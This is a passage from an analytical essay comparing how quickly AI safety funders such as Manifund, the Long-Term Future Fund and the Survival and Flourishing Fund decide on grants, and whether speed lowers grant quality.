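Many funders take more than five weeks to reply. If Long had applied to one of them, he would have been looking for work in the meantime and might well have found a job. But he was already prominent and had good contacts at the AI companies, and much else could have happened in the year before Eleos began, so he might have founded it anyway. Since the grant was only $7,200, even a modest chance that it made the difference would justify it.

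### The plans for 2026

Manifund wants at least $2 million for its next regranting programme, enough for 10 to 15 regrantors to start with $100,000 each. Its $5 million target would give 15 proven regrantors $200,000 each and 20 others $50,000 each, with some money left to increase the best regrantors' budgets. Manifund's *Who we'd like as regrantors* names several dozen candidates, but not all of them had agreed, and Manifund was still raising the money. It also invites people with at least $50,000 of their own to become regrantors and leave the paperwork to Manifund.

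The alignment researcher Leo Gao had already tried this. He asked Chen for help with the logistics of making very small grants, sent a document and opened the programme the same day. He wanted unusual, ambitious ideas that other funders might hesitate to fund, and by July 2026 he had made ten grants of $10,000, according to Manifund's *Find funding, fast*.

That month Manifund also handled the payments for a $1 million round by grantmaking.ai, a new platform that lists AI safety projects that need money. Three Manifund regrantors reviewed applications for grants of $5,000 to $50,000. Manifund's *grantmaking.ai* page promised final decisions by 28 July to anyone who applied by 13 July. Someone who applied at the deadline would therefore wait up to 15 days, which is longer than Manifund's under-a-week figure, but the 15 days are counted from the date of application.

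## Does deciding faster mean choosing worse?

A reviewer in a hurry favours applicants whose names they recognise or whom their friends vouch for, and turns down everyone else more readily. The fast programmes give some reason to worry about this. Much of Fast Grants' money went to the top universities, and the people most likely to get a quick answer from Manifund are those a regrantor already knows.

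A fast funder may also approve grants that a slower one would stop. A funder finds a conflict of interest only if someone asks who works for whom. Some AI safety projects could do harm, for instance by helping companies build more powerful systems sooner, and recovering the grant wouldn't undo that harm.

The lack of a second opinion can make harmful grants much more likely. Suppose a harmful project looks good to one competent judge in 20. If 13 regrantors consider it independently and any of them can fund it, the chance that at least one will is 1 − 0.95¹³, or about 49%. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. A panel of five that votes by majority would approve the project about 0.1% of the time. However, the majority rule would also block good projects that only one judge appreciates. The curse comes from letting people decide alone, so 13 regrantors who each took a year would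 still face it unless the extra time made them less likely to err.

### The queue at the Long-Term Future Fund

The LTFF accepted applications at any time and made small grants to individuals and new groups. It was part of EA Funds, which reports more than 820 LTFF grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million. In 2020 the fund received 211 applications and made 34 grants. In the year to March 2023 it received 878 and made 263. Its managers had other jobs and generally gave it three to ten hours a week.

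The fund's payout report (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives a median response time of 29 days between January 2022 and April 2023. Asya Bergal, who chaired the fund, put the mean at 54 days, though she calculated it over the fund's whole history and warned that it was unstable. A mean so far above the median suggests that a minority of applicants waited a very long time, and Bergal admitted that some had. She also said the fund couldn't reliably answer urgent applications in time.

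Waiting longer for an LTFF decision didn't necessarily mean getting more review. By default, one manager examined each application and Bergal reviewed it second, so she became a bottleneck as the number of applications grew. The LTFF therefore depended heavily on one person's judgement, much as Manifund does. One former manager decided not to return partly because the money moved mainly within existing social circles, with little supervision. Bergal had no particular reason to think that grant quality had declined while the queue grew, but nobody seems to have measured it.

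The latest figures date from March 2024, when Caleb Parikh, who ran EA Funds, reported a mean of 25 days and a median of 20 across all its funds. He counted only applications from the previous 90 days, which left out anyone who had been waiting longer.

The LTFF is closing, so there will be no newer figures for it. According to *Closing the LTFF* (2026), the managers had other work that felt more valuable, and many of the unusual grants they liked best created legal risk for the charity behind the fund. The announcement also expresses doubt that evaluators' hours are the main constraint on giving away billions well, and puts more weight on noticing important things that others have missed.

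The LTFF's successor, the Transformative AI Fund, has full-time staff. EA Funds calls quick and reliable answers a top priority but won't promise a turnaround time until it is confident it can meet it. It planned to publish its first quarterly report by the end of 2026. Donors can't yet judge the new fund's choices either. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026) says the charity won't rely on its evaluation of the LTFF, because the new fund has a different team and scope.

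### An applicant who stopped taking clients

A long wait can hurt an applicant who would have coped with a quick refusal. In October 2023 a psychotherapist asked the EA Infrastructure Fund, a sister fund of the LTFF, to pay for therapy for people who couldn't afford it. According to the website, grants usually took 21 days, and he gave 24 November as his deadline. Since a therapist can't drop clients at short notice, he stopped taking new ones in advance.

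At the end of January the fund told him it was interested in a grant on different terms, subject to legal review. He took this as a yes and made promises to other people. By March, after almost five months and 35 emails, he still had no decision. He wrote that the delay had cost him money, harmed his reputation and affected his mental health.

Parikh apologised for the poor communication. He said he had given aims rather than firm commitments, and hadn't known that the applicant had stopped taking clients. He added that grants for mental health support are legally complicated because the charity has to show a public benefit. The applicant replied with a quote from an email in which Parikh had assured him of an update "within the next few days". A colleague who had assessed the application also apologised, and doubted that the fund had recently had more than the equivalent of a quarter of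 a full-time worker.

The applicant was unwise to treat interest as a commitment. But the colleague had made a final recommendation by 30 November, less than six weeks after the application. Most of the next three months went to legal screening and unanswered emails, and the fund learned little in that time about whether the project was any good.

### Five months at the Survival and Flourishing Fund

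The Survival and Flourishing Fund closed applications for its 2026 main round on 22 April and expected to announce its recommendations in September, five months later. Manifund once waited about as long for a $90,000 grant from the fund. Chen thought that round was unusually slow and said earlier ones had taken two or three months.

One of the 2026 evaluators published a long complaint, *SFF is very suboptimal* (2026). SFF had told evaluators to expect 30 hours of work, but the required tasks took much longer. One task was to look at the top of each of 150 to 200 applications and score them for interest in an hour, or 18 to 24 seconds per application. The evaluator believed they had not read any application in full. Evaluators often worked from AI summaries, the software lost some of their edits, and many of them had never made grants before.

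The head of the organisation that runs SFF replied that there had been about 200 proposals, up from about 120 in 2025. Evaluators had to skim all of them but form opinions on only 50, and they could divide up the deeper investigations. He also said that a shorter application form would attract more low-effort applications, which would take evaluators' attention away from the others.

Mowshowitz, who served in the same round, thought the specific criticisms were valid. He has always spent more than 30 hours on SFF, sometimes several times that, and still felt short of time. His overall view was nevertheless positive, and his fellow evaluator guessed that SFF's grants probably achieve more than half of what a better system could with the same money.

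An individual grantor has already judged most of these projects before the committee considers them. To be sure of consideration, an applicant must first win an advance grant, and over 95% of the applications that SFF evaluated in past rounds had one. Grantors approved more than $8 million in advance grants in April and May 2026, compared with a main-track budget of $10–20 million. SFF says that most organisations receive the money within a month of approval, so many applicants had some funding long before September.

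### How long does anyone spend reading?

Fast Grants' 20 reviewers spent perhaps 400 to 800 hours in total on 6,000 applications. That averages four to eight minutes per application, though the ones that won money got more. At SFF, an evaluator who spends 30 hours on 200 applications averages nine minutes on each, or 36 minutes if they look only at the required 50. The main track had six evaluators, so the average application got about 54 minutes in all, and more if the others spent as much time as Mowshowitz.

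SFF therefore gave each application roughly seven to 13 times as much reading as Fast Grants did, but took about 75 times as long to decide. An evaluator could do 30 hours of reading in one working week. Some of the remaining time is useful, because referees need time to reply and evaluators to argue. But much of it is spent fitting the work around other jobs and settling budgets. At Lightspeed in 2023, Habryka had allowed a week for deciding how much money to distribute and through which evaluators, but he came to expect it to take three.

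A regrantor can decide quickly and still look closely. Joel Becker, who funded Robert Long's five weeks of research, estimated that his eight grants would have needed about 59 hours of work. Chen guessed that Becker had also looked into 16 projects he didn't fund, which would average about two and a half hours per project. Becker had expected to find projects mainly through his large professional network, but only one grant came from asking people he knew for suggestions, and only the grant to Long depended on private knowledge. Becker is just one careful regrantor with a small budget, but his example shows that a quick funder doesn't have to fund only people it knows.

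### What must a slow decision gain?

Suppose a project produces value at a steady rate until a fixed date, after which its work no longer matters. If that date is 36 months away, a five-month wait reduces the project's value by 5/36, or 14%. If it is 12 months away, the reduction is 5/12, or 42%.

Now suppose that a funder who decides at once picks projects that succeed 30% of the time. To do equally well, a slower funder needs a success rate of 30% divided by the share of value that remains after the wait:

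| Time left | Wait | Value lost | Success rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 months | 1 month | 3% | 31% |
| 36 months | 5 months | 14% | 35% |
| 12 months | 1 month | 8% | 33% |
| 12 months | 5 months | 42% | 51% |

Careful reviewers might well raise a success rate from 30% to 35%. Reaching 51% is much harder, because nobody knows in advance which research will work. A one-month wait, close to the LTFF's median, needs only a small improvement to justify it in either case.

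The calculation assumes that the projects cost the same, that all successes are equally valuable and that failures are worth nothing. It also assumes that no work can begin before the decision and that the money arrives when the decision is made. If an advance grant lets the project start early, the loss is smaller than calculated.

Harmful grants can change the answer. Suppose 5% of the quick funder's grants each do as much harm as a success does good, reducing its net result from 30 points per hundred grants to 25. With 36 months left, a slow funder that avoids all the harm but otherwise chooses no better gets 30 × 31/36, or about 26, slightly more than the quick funder. With 12 months left, it gets only 17.5. The five-month wait would then be worthwhile only if each harmful grant did at least two and a half times as much harm as a success does good. Some mistakes in AI safety could be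 that bad, but most small salary grants could not.

The effect of waiting on applicants, however, favors faster decisions. The table counts only the delay to funded projects, but people who are eventually turned down wait too, and some of them put other work on hold. Others leave, and EA Funds argues that applicants who can't get money in time may choose a PhD or a safer job instead. If a fifth of the good projects disappeared during a five-month wait, and the funder could not replace them, the success rate needed with 36 months left would rise from 35% to about 44%. An applicant who keeps working at a paid job during the wait loses much less.

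The most important factor is how much time is left, and Manifund thinks there is little. It cites AI 2040, a forecast in which the leading AI company is three months ahead of its rivals when it fully automates its own research, and concludes that helping a safety project start three months earlier is "really valuable".

The company's three-month lead limits how long it could slow down for safety without losing first place, but we can't infer from it what a safety group would achieve with three extra months. Manifund's conclusion is easier to defend as an argument about deadlines. If safety work has to be finished before AI research is automated, starting three months earlier saves 8% of a project's value when automation is 36 months away and 25% when it is 12 months away.

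Finishing a project early would gain little if automated researchers could quickly redo the work afterwards, unless people needed the results to keep those systems under control. But research groups usually get better with practice, and a late start takes months away from the end of a project, when the group is at its best. A delay could therefore do more harm than the table suggests.

### The NSF's one in ten

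There is little direct evidence on whether quick grants turn out worse. Supporters sometimes cite the NSF's Small Grants for Exploratory Research, which ran from 1990 to 2006. In the essay *A Decade of Small, Fast Grants at the NSF*, the head of the Experiment Foundation, a small science funder, calls the scheme "wildly effective" because one grant in ten led to transformative results.

*Evaluating transformative research programmes* (Wagner and Alexander, 2013) reports an NSF-commissioned evaluation of 4,972 grants worth $284 million. An NSF programme officer could approve each grant after reading a few pages, without outside reviewers. Most applicants had talked to the officer first, which helps explain why 76% of applications succeeded in 2005, more than three times the rate for reviewed proposals. Wagner and Alexander credit more than 10% of the grants with spectacular results, such as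 creating new fields of research, and compare this with a National Academies estimate that about 3% of research projects would be transformative.

The comparison is weak evidence. There was no control group, and the 3% was an expectation for research projects in general. The evaluators surveyed more than 4,000 grantees and 80% responded, but the grantees were judging their own work. The evaluators then chose case studies from projects that the grantee or the programme officer already thought transformative, and used citations and other documents to check that the results were significant. They don't say how many successes the 10% represents. They also excluded grants for urgent work such as disaster research, where speed matters most.

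The grantees' later proposals are better evidence. Most grantees used their results, or planned to, as the basis for an ordinary grant application. Of those known to have applied, 73% had succeeded and 9% were still waiting, so ordinary reviewers seem to have liked much of the work that a single officer had backed. But grantees with poor results were less likely to apply, and the small grant had given the others useful data.

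The study is strong evidence that dropping outside review doesn't ruin a funder's choices, at least when the decision is made by an expert who has discussed the idea with the applicant. It doesn't show that funders choose better without outside review. Wagner and Alexander thought the scheme had too many successes for one meant to take risks, and suspected that the officers were still avoiding risk.

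### Three grants that Manifund had doubts about

Richardson reviewed Manifund's past grants in 2025 and picked out three that seemed a poor fit for regranting. Chen added that Manifund didn't consider them bad grants, and that some of the recipients deserved much more money. He said other funders or direct donations could have served them just as well.

The first was $200,000 from Leopold Aschenbrenner to Epoch AI, an organisation that studies AI progress, to pilot a new benchmark (a standard test for AI systems). The proposal was confidential and gave the public very little information. Richardson worried that companies might use the benchmark to train more capable models. Epoch already had other large funders, though Aschenbrenner noted that none of them was paying for this project.

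Secrecy and size were the main problems here. A longer wait would not have made the proposal public, but a second expert could have read it in confidence and considered the risk. This is the closest of the three to the harmful grant critics fear, although Richardson wasn't sure it was harmful.

In the second case, Dan Hendrycks gave $250,000 to a project of the Center for AI Safety, which he directs. The project became AI Frontiers, a publication whose editor-in-chief is Hendrycks. Richardson liked its early articles and thought the grant was a reasonable use of money, but argued that a donor who wanted to support Hendrycks's own work could simply give to his organisation. Hendrycks objected to being on the list. He said that AI Frontiers was only a couple of weeks old, and that his earlier grant for the WMDP benchmark had similar features and had had more time to show results.

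That is a fair complaint about judging the publication so early, but it doesn't address the conflict of interest. Hendrycks's role was no secret, so the conflict could have been identified without waiting months. The person who stood to benefit also recommended the grant, and asking another regrantor to approve it might have taken a day.

The third grant was $100,000 from Adam Gleave to SaferAI, a French group that works on AI risk management and policy. Richardson feared that its leaders were too inexperienced for how fast it was growing. Gleave stood by the grant, saying that SaferAI was one of very few policy groups in the EU to have gained any traction and that it couldn't take money from Open Philanthropy, the field's largest funder.

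Haste doesn't explain this one either. Gleave had raised the same concern about the leadership in his comments, and so had SaferAI in its proposal. He took the risk knowingly, and a committee might have done the same after a longer discussion.

Chen noticed that each of the three grants was for at least $100,000, went to an established organisation with other funders, and came from a single, extremely busy regrantor. Becker had noticed something similar in 2023, when more than 30% of Manifund's money went to three recipients, including the LTFF, that he thought had no special need for regranting. A busy regrantor with a large budget can spend it quickly by making a large grant to a well-known group, so a shortage of time probably affected which projects these regrantors considered. Chen's remedy for 2025 was to have more regrantors with smaller budgets. This limits how much money any one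 of them can misallocate, but each grant still usually depends on one person's judgment.
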